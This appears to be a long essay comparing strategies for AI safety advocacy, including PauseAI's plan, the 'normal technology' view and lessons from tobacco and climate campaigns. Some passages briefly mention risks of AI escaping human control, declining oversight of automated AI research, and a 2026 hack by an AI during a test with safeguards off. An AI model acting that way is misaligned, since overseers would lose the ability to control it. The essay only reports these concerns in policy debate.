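Elmore is right that the experts she spoke to were too pessimistic. But she chose examples of proposals that had gained acceptance, and plenty of radical proposals stay outside the Overton window for decades without anybody writing about them. Her examples also don't show that campaigners caused the change, since AI became much more capable over the same three years.

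### How large a committed minority has to be

Earlier theories and case studies had suggested that if opinion can tip, it takes anywhere from 10 to 40 percent of a group to tip it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*.

The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know how large their group was. Even so, every group quickly settled on one name.

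The researchers then added confederates, who secretly worked for them and always used a different name. They ran five trials, each comparing a group in which confederates made up less than 25 percent with one in which they made up at least that much. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In the groups with larger minorities, which ranged from 25 to 31 percent, a majority switched every time, and usually a large one. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference, as Ben did on the council.

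Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold near this level from a simple model in which people remember their last dozen or so encounters and choose the name most likely to pay. The model correctly predicted 80 percent of participants' choices. The predicted threshold is higher if people have longer memories, and slightly higher if they are biased towards the old convention, but it stays well below half. The researchers warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure.

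Applying the number to national policy would be a mistake. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, and the AI campaign groups have supporters in the thousands. More importantly, participants in the experiment didn't care which name won as long as they matched their partners, whereas AI companies stand to lose a great deal from a pause and can pay lobbyists to prevent one. The participants also met each other at random, while people outside the experiment mostly talk to friends and colleagues. Finally, the new name took effect as soon as people used it, but a legislature has to pass a law before it can take effect.

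The experiment is a closer match for the norms that movements try to change along the way, such as whether it is embarrassing to mention extinction at work. People partly follow each other on such norms, and a quarter of the members is a realistic target in a small professional community. Even there, campaigners can get discouraged or change their minds, which the experiment's confederates never did. The experiment does give a reason not to treat slow early progress as proof of failure, because the groups with a minority of 21 percent or less hardly moved, and nothing in their behaviour showed how near they were to tipping.

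### What PauseAI thinks a pause requires

PauseAI's strategy, which da Rui and Fournes set out in mid-2026, combines several of these ideas. They think an international pause needs five things:

- public demand strong enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty
- enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course
- political will in several major powers, so that staying out becomes unattractive
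- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- people able to turn a sudden event into political action before the moment passes

PauseAI works on public demand, political will across countries and readiness to use an event. It leaves elite opinion and the framework mostly to experts and policy organisations. If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 3 percent. PauseAI expects each condition to make the others more likely, which would improve the odds, because a politician who sees public demand is more likely to listen to an expert. In the comments on the post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia wrote that he first guessed the chance of a treaty was about 15 percent. He had since raised his estimate, but it was still far below 50 percent.

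*Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a PauseAI member, makes the same point with a thought experiment. To enforce an international pause of even five minutes, which sounds useless, governments would first have to negotiate a treaty, agree on inspections and give up some sovereignty, and voters would have to back them. The essay concludes that trying to win a pause is the best way to find the obstacles to one.

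Political will in several countries is probably the hardest condition for PauseAI to influence. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how a new norm spreads between governments. Campaigners first have to persuade governments one at a time. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, a "norm cascade" begins, in which others follow with much less pressure at home because they want to be seen as respectable members of the international community. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

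They added that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Most countries could ban land mines without the United States, Russia or China, but a pause in frontier AI would have little effect without the United States and China. PauseAI has no organised presence in China, and its American namesake is a separate group. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes' post gave this as his main reason for not donating, and guessed that American advocacy was three times as likely as Australian advocacy to lead to a treaty. PauseAI volunteers replied that Australia has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, and that countries such as Indonesia and Singapore could propose terms that neither power would have to see as a surrender. Da Rui and Fournes want to start chapters in Asia but have not yet done so.

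### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI hopes to reach what da Rui and Fournes call critical mass in two to three years. Its main method is to have organisers train other organisers, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement. Local group leaders are supposed to teach members to do the work and then help the best of them start their own groups.

This method is appealing because it compounds. If 100 organisers each train one more every six months, there will be 6,400 after three years. But the result is very sensitive to how many people leave and how long training takes. If a quarter of the organisers drop out at the end of each six months, the total after three years is only about 1,140. If nobody leaves but training takes a year, the total is 800. Da Rui and Fournes admit that early chapters sometimes collapsed when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away.

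Some research supports building a movement early. Advocates cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause, and those who turned up differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were taking part and experience of organising. Centola later found, similarly, that people will take a risky public position after hearing about it repeatedly from several people they trust, but that a broadcast alone seldom persuades them. PauseAI's own evidence is more anecdotal. Within weeks of its Brussels conference, attendees founded a Belgian chapter and organised large events in Czechia.

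Organising is also a skill, and beginners are bad at it. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia describes spending about six hours on his first email to a politician, then arriving badly unprepared for his first meeting with a politician's staff. A year later, his chapter was giving new volunteers sample emails and sending experienced people with them to meetings. His story supports starting before a crisis, though it also suggests that a volunteer needs months rather than decades to become useful.

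The plan's weakest part is its schedule. Da Rui and Fournes never say how many people would make a critical mass, so nobody could tell whether they had reached it. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years, but only with ten times its resources. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. Two to three years from mid-2026 would end between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Leicht predicts a window that would close with the November 2028 election, so the movement could be ready just after it closes.

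### Whether a window needs an organised public

Da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who use it for a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual membership. They believe only an existing movement can turn such a surge into policy. *Explaining the Joke* adds that people will interpret a disaster through whatever story they already believe. Its author thinks the American left sees AI as overhyped and another tool of greedy corporations, while the right sees a race that America must win against China. If nobody offers another story beforehand, a serious accident may only strengthen those two stories.

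Some people who have taken part in mass protests doubt that preparation matters so much. Big protests seldom grow out of years of small ones, and a campaign that has stayed small for many months will probably remain small. The 2012 protests against SOPA, an American copyright bill, grew huge within weeks, and Congress shelved the bill. The demonstrations against Stuttgart 21, a railway project in southern Germany, also seemed sudden to some participants.

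But those protests could draw on older networks, including internet-rights groups in the first case and a long tradition of environmental protest in the second. Germany's reaction to the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 is a better test, since every country saw the same disaster. Germany had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s and a Green Party that had already helped legislate a phase-out. Within days, Angela Merkel's government suspended its recent decision to keep reactors running longer, and by the summer parliament had voted to close them all by 2022. France, which relied far more on nuclear power and had a weaker movement against it, kept its reactors. The comparison supports preparation, but Germany's movement had been developing for more than thirty years by then, compared with three years so far for PauseAI.

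PauseAI built a system for alerting volunteers to sudden events and has used it once, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Many volunteers said the alert helped them understand the news and explain it to others. Da Rui and Fournes report no effect on policy. According to Leicht, officials did respond to Mythos, because banks had alarmed them.

The restriction on Claude Fable is a harder case for PauseAI. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, pointed out that the White House acted without any visible public demand. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a movement behind them, but argued that they are much less likely to agree to a lasting international pause without one, since a pause would constrain both a powerful industry and their own ambitions. He added that the next president can reverse a unilateral measure overnight. A newer version, Claude Fable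 5.2, is now available to the public, which fits his point that such measures can be short-lived.

### Who might take the movement over

Even a movement that grows in time could end up serving someone else's goals. TsviBT, who supports public advocacy, relayed this objection from a private discussion in a comment on da Rui and Fournes' post. More skilled political actors could redirect widespread public anger to entrench the biggest AI companies or to leave China alone in the lead. His source gave the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways and which, in many historians' view, came to protect them. Quiet negotiation might be safer, since outsiders are less able to hijack a process they cannot see.

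Another commenter replied that the railway example concerns a regulator, so it counts against any attempt at regulation, including one that insiders arrange in private. PauseAI's representatives accepted that the danger is real and said they had designed the organisation to resist it. They ask for one specific thing, an international pause, so that members can tell when somebody offers them a substitute. Chapters run themselves but must follow a common charter, and the central organisation can stop them using its name. As an example, one volunteer said that when a member proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham scheme of the same kind, as polluters had done.

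These safeguards protect PauseAI's name better than they protect the wider movement, because a politician who borrows the slogan has no licence to revoke. PauseAI's own recruits are also a challenge, since its Australian director estimates that about half of them are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who joined the London march in February 2026 over present-day harms came to agree on a pause of their own accord. A commenter who was there disputes this, saying that the organising groups had settled on the demand in advance, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction.

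Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks fears about involving the public are exaggerated. She says some of her colleagues imagine the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that campaigners would be reckless to wake. She worries less about badly designed rules because she thinks too little regulation could be catastrophic, while too much would do little harm by comparison. She argues that clumsy rules will mostly just slow AI down more than anyone intended. She also doubts that a society that stopped AI development would take an extremely long time to restart it, and compares people who worry about this to a burning man who refuses water in case he can never get warm again.

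This is a good answer to people who want to keep the public out until experts have perfected the rules. It is a less persuasive answer to concerns about capture, or to Leicht's warning that a pause in one country would move development to another. In both cases, the public could get a law that looked like a victory while the most dangerous work continued at the same speed.

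## The case that there is time for gradual change

Leicht and PauseAI disagree about how to use the next few years, but both treat them as decisive. Other writers think there is more time. They accept that AI models are improving fast, but expect the effects on work and institutions to arrive slowly enough for ordinary politics to keep up.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of this argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or a scientific breakthrough.

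### Why effects lag behind capabilities

When a laboratory trains a model that can read X-rays, Narayanan and Kapoor call this invention. When a company turns the model into a product that works with hospital software, they call it innovation, or application development. Diffusion is the wider process in which hospitals start using the product, radiologists learn when to trust it, and courts decide who is liable for its mistakes. The laboratory might finish its work in months while the hospitals take years.

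The stages move at different speeds because different things hold them back. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, since losing a game is harmless. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but crashes do harm, so developers could extend the loop only a little at a time. It took them more than two decades.

Products can also fail in ways that laboratory tests miss. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. Fear of such failures makes institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software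 to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

Their main historical example is electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

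Companies can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, which seems to weaken the comparison. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. But they also mention that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so companies can remove at least some barriers to use by changing their products.

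If the argument is right, campaigners may have decades to influence how hospitals, employers and police forces use AI. They also don't need to wait for proof of future danger. As a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out, the argument does not count against laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Resilience instead of emergency measures

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted this argument about the economy but not about safety. He thought AI's dangers were abnormal because AI gains new abilities that even its developers do not foresee. He also thought these dangers justified extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling some products.

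Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. They don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger reasons for them. The pause that PauseAI wants has the first two features, though a treaty that legislatures ratify would avoid the third.

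Their main objection is that restrictions on dangerous models will not hold. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep an AI ability from spreading would have to license new models and restrict open ones, and it would have to tighten these controls as AI advanced. They point out that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

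They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, the lasting defences were better browsers and operating systems, faster patching, and rewards for people who reported flaws. They want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic biology products and governments to track dangerous materials, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

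But building resilience has a deadline too. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. If dangerous abilities become widely available within months, schools, hospitals and power companies have only those months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that American government is bad at the patient work this requires, which involves many agencies and a lot of money. They warn that policymakers who neglect this work will be forced into harsher and less effective measures. Somebody has to press policymakers to do it. Leicht doubts that reporting rules can rouse anybody, and the same doubt applies to software patching.

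### How they have responded to the advances of 2026

Rapid progress does not by itself contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because they never said that capabilities would stall. They wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their view is therefore consistent, but no benchmark result can test it. Better tests are whether AI starts to improve itself and how quickly people adopt it for consequential tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to watch the speed of adoption.

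Much of their work in 2026 concerns what the new models can do in practice. A paper they co-wrote in February proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, since reliability has lagged (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, but they accepted that agents could now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

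They have become more interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 guide they said they had barely discussed it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless such a discontinuity arrives. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were launching a research organisation whose first agenda item was measuring self-improvement.

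Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. The paper dates from July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

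### Muddling through

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, describes the dispute over resilience as a choice between one big intervention and many small ones. The classic defence of small interventions is *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. In the first, an official ranks every relevant value, works out the consequences of every possible policy and picks the best. Lindblom argued that nobody can do this for a complicated problem, because people disagree about the ranking and the necessary knowledge does not exist. In practice, officials use the second way. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, look at the results and adjust it.

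He thought they were right to work this way. Officials have usually seen the results of similar small steps, so they can predict the results of the next one better than those of a large change. Each step tests the last prediction, and they can often correct a mistake quickly. People with different aims can also agree on a step. In his example, liberals supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce unions' demands for private pensions. Similarly, people who fear extinction and people who fear for their jobs could both vote for a rule that makes AI companies report accidents.

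In a follow-up twenty years later, Lindblom argued that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large one, because each small change arouses less opposition. This is probably the best answer an incrementalist can give to people who say there is no time, although it still requires someone to win the small changes in quick succession.

Another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, replied to Lindblom in 1964 that small steps are enough only if existing policies are broadly satisfactory, and if both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same from one step to the next. AI meets the last two conditions poorly, as the training-compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act showed. Officials learn less from one step if the technology has changed by the time they take the next.

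### How climate campaigners broke up the problem

Steve Newman made a similar case for patience in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, published in Second Thoughts in the spring of 2023. He recalls that climate change once looked hopeless. Stopping it meant changing power stations, transport, heating and industry in every country, and solar panels in 1975 cost about 400 times as much as when he wrote.

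Progress on climate change came gradually. Engineers made solar panels and batteries cheaper, which made it easier for politicians to require or subsidise them. Where campaigners could not get an elegant policy such as a carbon price, they settled for a messy collection of efficiency standards, rebates and research grants. Newman expects AI safety to need a similar mix. He advises campaigners to start with small victories and to build organisations before settling on an agenda. Many details of America's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which included large climate subsidies, were fairly new, but some of the groups that helped write them were much older.

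Newman acknowledges that the comparison with climate change fails in places. Scientists can measure warming, but AI risk, as Leicht also points out, is much harder to observe. Clean energy eventually became cheaper than dirty energy, but Newman doubts that safe AI will ever be more profitable than unsafe AI. He also expected AI to move faster than climate change, which would require either faster safety work or regulation that slows AI down. His reassurance that the really serious risks lay in the medium and long term is more than three years old.

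### Campaigning on a deadline

The climate movement also offers a warning about deadlines. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), written by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, describes how campaigners organised around a limit of 1.5°C of warming until many people imagined it as a cliff edge. Scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures, some with effects that unfold over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost, and started saying that every fraction of a degree mattered.

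The author thinks the movement also neglected adaptation, meaning preparing for the warming it failed to prevent. Al Gore dismissed adaptation in 1992 as a kind of laziness. He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation remained underfunded. The two mistakes are related, since people who think everything depends on not crossing a threshold have little reason to plan for what happens if it is crossed. The author advises AI campaigners to find preparations that would be useful whichever forecast proves right.

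Deadlines can also wear supporters out. A reader of Newman's essay complained that climate campaigners keep announcing catastrophes a decade or so away. Young people who believe them reach their thirties, see that little has changed and learn that the warnings began before they were born.

Even so, the 1.5°C target was useful. *Notes from the other existential risk* acknowledges that it focused people's minds and gave them something to hold governments to. AI may also have a real point of no return. Newman makes an exception for the point at which AI escapes human control, but says that nobody can base a safety target on it because nobody knows where it lies. If the world misses 1.5°C, people can still fight for 1.6°C, but there may be no similar fallback after losing control of a superintelligence.

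AI campaigners already have this problem. Jacob Coxon mentioned the end of the decade in his warning when he resigned from Anthropic, and if 2030 arrives without a disaster, opponents will remind everyone of it. They would be wrong to treat the lack of a disaster as a refutation, because if the chance of one by 2030 was 20 percent, it probably would not happen. But that is hard to explain in a slogan. Campaigners could avoid naming a year by tying their demand to an event, such as AI taking over most AI research, though they would then have to agree on how to tell when it had happened.

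Neither climate writer tells campaigners to wait. The 2026 essay notes that Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods led to little change relative to the problem. It borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's view that a crisis leads to rapid change only when it coincides with a disruptive movement and ready ideas. Its author thinks AI governance has plenty of ideas but lacks a broad movement, a view close to PauseAI's.

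### Progress inside AI companies

AI companies adopt AI quickly, even if hospitals do not. A developer already understands its new model, needs no customer to buy it, and can immediately use it to develop the next one. In February 2026, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the leading American laboratories had begun automating large parts of their research. He predicted that their effective workforces would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cited a report that Claude was writing 70 to 90 percent of the code Anthropic used to develop future models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

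Slow diffusion in the rest of the economy does not slow this work. Harm can also begin before a product reaches customers. Many people saw a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a warning about autonomous AI. Others played it down because the hack came from a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. If it did, the hack happened during development, a stage that Narayanan and Kapoor consider less important because they argue that AI's risks arise when people deploy it.

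Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on an AI system's power lie mostly outside it, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is persuasive about medicine, where even a drug designed by a brilliant model has to go through clinical trials. It is less persuasive about hacking, because a model can reach its targets through the computers it already uses. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, makes the related objection that gradual effects at first would not mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

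### Errors that are hard to see or survive

Lindblom's method works only if officials notice a mistake and can still correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples differ widely in how easy mistakes are to notice. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually find out whose car it was. Cruise, which deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

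Mistakes inside AI companies could be even harder to see. In *Import AI 443* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports on a workshop about automated AI research. Participants expected human oversight of research to decline as AI took on more of the work. They also thought that faster progress would make it harder for researchers, executives, policymakers and the public to notice dangerous developments and intervene.

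The second condition fails if people can't recover from the first serious mistake, as might happen with a superintelligence that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that resilience makes more mistakes survivable, and that emergency measures can also be hard to undo. They fear that treating each powerful new technology as abnormal would permanently expand governments' power over what people may build and publish. That is a serious danger, but it is less permanent than extinction because a later government could still repeal those powers. Their answer is much stronger for fraud and most cyberattacks, because people can learn from the damage. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although mistakes there could be among the hardest to reverse.

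Small steps can themselves make mistakes visible. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency requirements, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, as do many people who think AI is far from a normal technology. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these measures.

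## How long tobacco control, climate advocacy and other movements took

The usual figure for tobacco control, 34 years, runs from an official report to a legal settlement. Scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer long before the report, and campaigners won several binding rules before the settlement. Climate advocacy also took 34 years if measured from a 1988 Senate hearing to the first large American climate law in 2022, but Congress cut back much of that law three years later. Anyone who uses these movements to judge what is possible for AI has to decide which dates to count.

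### Tobacco control

In 1950 two pairs of researchers compared lung cancer patients with similar people who did not have the disease, and found more smokers among the patients. The British pair, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, had not known that Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham were doing a parallel study in the United States, according to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*. Larger studies followed, and *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientific acceptance of the link to 1954.

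The public took much longer to accept that smoking causes lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the major tobacco companies met to plan a joint response to the evidence, and they soon set up a research committee whose first director publicly doubted it. CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) reports that Americans then smoked slightly less for a year or so, before smoking more than ever. It also reports that 41 percent of people in a 1954 poll thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer. In 1966 another pollster found that 40 percent thought it a major cause, while a third were unsure. Surgeon General Leroy Burney named smoking in 1959 as the main reason for the rise in lung cancer, but he published his statement in a medical journal and did not see a public campaign as part of his job.

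His successor, Luther Terry, thought harder about how people would receive the evidence. In 1962 he set out to choose a committee of ten scientists from a list of about 150. Medical associations, federal agencies and the tobacco industry's lobby group could each strike off any name, and Terry excluded anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking. The committee reviewed existing studies, without doing new research, and concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Because the tobacco companies had helped to choose the committee through their lobby group, it was harder for them to call its conclusion biased.

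In 1965, when 42.4 percent of adults smoked, Congress required warning labels on cigarette packets. The label said only that smoking "may be" hazardous, and the same law stopped the Federal Trade Commission from regulating cigarette advertising for four years. CDC notes that observers at the time thought the industry had accepted a label to avoid something worse.

In 1967 a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, found a quicker route by persuading the Federal Communications Commission that broadcasters who ran cigarette advertisements also had to give time to the other side. The three main television networks showed 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968. The messages probably helped to reduce smoking, as annual consumption per adult fell from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress went further and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. But with no cigarette advertisements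 to answer, broadcasters no longer had to carry the anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose again for a while. The cigarette companies moved their money into print, more than doubling their spending on magazine advertisements by 1976.

Local campaigns against smoking in public began in the early 1970s, when nonsmokers formed groups to demand clean air indoors. There was little evidence yet that other people's smoke was dangerous, and many members simply disliked it. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, Connecticut restricted it in restaurants a year later, and in 1977 Berkeley became the first city to do the same. Stronger evidence arrived in the 1980s. In 1986 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop published a report concluding that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers, and that putting smokers at separate tables in the same room does not prevent it.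 Between 1985 and 1988 the number of communities with laws against smoking in public almost quadrupled, to more than 300. By 1990 Congress had in effect banned smoking on all domestic flights.

Smokers had been suing tobacco companies since the 1950s and losing, largely because the companies argued that people had chosen to smoke. That defense did not apply to state governments, which sued to recover what they had spent through Medicaid on treating poor patients with smoking-related illness. Almost every state sued between 1993 and 1998. Documents leaked by a law firm employee, followed by millions of pages that the companies had to hand over, showed how much the industry had known about the dangers of smoking. A proposed national settlement needed legislation, but the Senate dropped it in June 1998. That November, 46 states reached a settlement that did not need Congress.

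The four largest companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying as long as they sell cigarettes in the country. *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, lists other terms, including bans on billboards, cartoon characters and paid product placement in films. The companies also had to publish their internal documents. The contents list of the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* includes limits on lobbying and the closure of the industry's lobby group and the research body that grew out of the 1953 meeting. States could spend the money as they liked, and only a few ever spent as much on preventing smoking as federal health officials recommended.

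The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given it the power. Congress granted that power in 2009, when smoking had already been falling for more than forty years. Washington Examiner's *Glance* (2014) gives adult smoking rates of 28.8 percent in 1987 and 24.1 percent in 1998, and Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, reports a rate of 9 percent for 2025. More than half of the fall since 1965 came before the 1998 settlement, which is usually treated as the end of the story.

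### Choosing the start and the win

Tobacco control took anywhere from one year to almost sixty, depending on which dates are used. The starting points in the table are the 1950 studies, the Surgeon General's report, and the founding of the first nonsmokers' group in 1971.

| Start | First warning-label law (1965) | First state limits on public smoking (1973) | Settlement (1998) | FDA authority (2009) |
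|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer studies, 1950 | 15 years | 23 years | 48 years | 59 years |
| Surgeon General's report, 1964 | 1 year | 9 years | 34 years | 45 years |
| Nonsmokers' groups, 1971 | – | 2 years | 27 years | 38 years |

The bottom row is the fairest measure of movement time, because neither the cancer researchers nor Terry's committee was a movement. It also has the shortest times, partly because the nonsmokers' groups could use twenty years of existing research.

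Tobacco control could be dated even earlier, to the beginning of the twentieth century, when religious leaders and temperance campaigners organised against cigarettes, mainly on moral grounds. Fifteen US states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes, but all had repealed their bans by 1927. The campaigners had quickly won the strongest policy in the history of American tobacco control without changing what most people thought of smoking.

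The choice of win matters more for AI. AI already has some wins comparable to the 1965 label, such as the three state laws on frontier AI safety, though today's campaign groups did not necessarily cause them. A pause is a much larger demand than anything in the table. None of the four wins stopped companies from selling cigarettes to adults, and the 2009 law forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes. A pause would stop AI companies from developing the better models that their investors are paying for. A demand of that size could take longer than 59 years.

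### Climate advocacy

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent certain the world's recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The same month, delegates at a conference in Toronto called for carbon dioxide emissions to fall by a fifth by 2005. Before the end of the year, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to review the science.

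A treaty followed within four years. In 1992 countries signed the United Nations climate convention in Rio de Janeiro, promising to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Nearly every country later joined, partly because the treaty, at the insistence of the United States, set no binding limits on emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits, but only for industrialised countries, which were to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels on average. That summer the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries. President Clinton never asked senators to ratify the protocol, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It took effect without the United States in 2005. The Toronto delegates had wanted emissions to be a fifth lower by that year, but emissions from fossil fuels were about a third higher.

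In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments let each country choose its own emissions target, which avoided another fight over who had to cut. The agreement has no penalty for missing a target. The United States Congress finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022. It offered companies and households hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and other support for clean energy, but put no overall limit on American emissions. Even so, it passed the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie.

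The United States has since reversed much of this. In July 2025 Congress ended many of the tax credits early. President Trump withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement for a second time, effective January 2026, and announced that month that it would also leave the 1992 convention.

Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that the world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, 0.4 percent less than last year. In 1988 it emitted about 22 billion. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) reports an uncertainty range from a 1.5 percent drop to a 0.6 percent rise, so emissions may not be falling. The projected drop is also partly due to the conflict with Iran, which reduced oil use. With deforestation and other land-use changes included, the projected total is 43.3 billion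 tonnes, the highest for any year in history according to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026).

Campaigners can point to slower growth in emissions. Total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year in the decade to 2025, compared with 1.9 percent in the decade before, according to Deccan Herald's *Fossil fuel carbon emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025). Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's demand for energy, although, according to Global Carbon Budget, they are not growing fast enough to bring emissions down permanently. Some of the most useful steps were national. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a market large enough to help make solar panels cheap for other countries. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024.

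Slow progress has hurt the climate movement more than it hurt tobacco control. When fewer people smoke, fewer people eventually die of it. But carbon dioxide accumulates, so temperatures keep rising until emissions are close to zero, and slower growth in emissions only delays the damage. In this respect, AI is more like climate than smoking. Once researchers have worked out how to build a more capable model, a later law cannot undo that knowledge, although it can stop them from going further.

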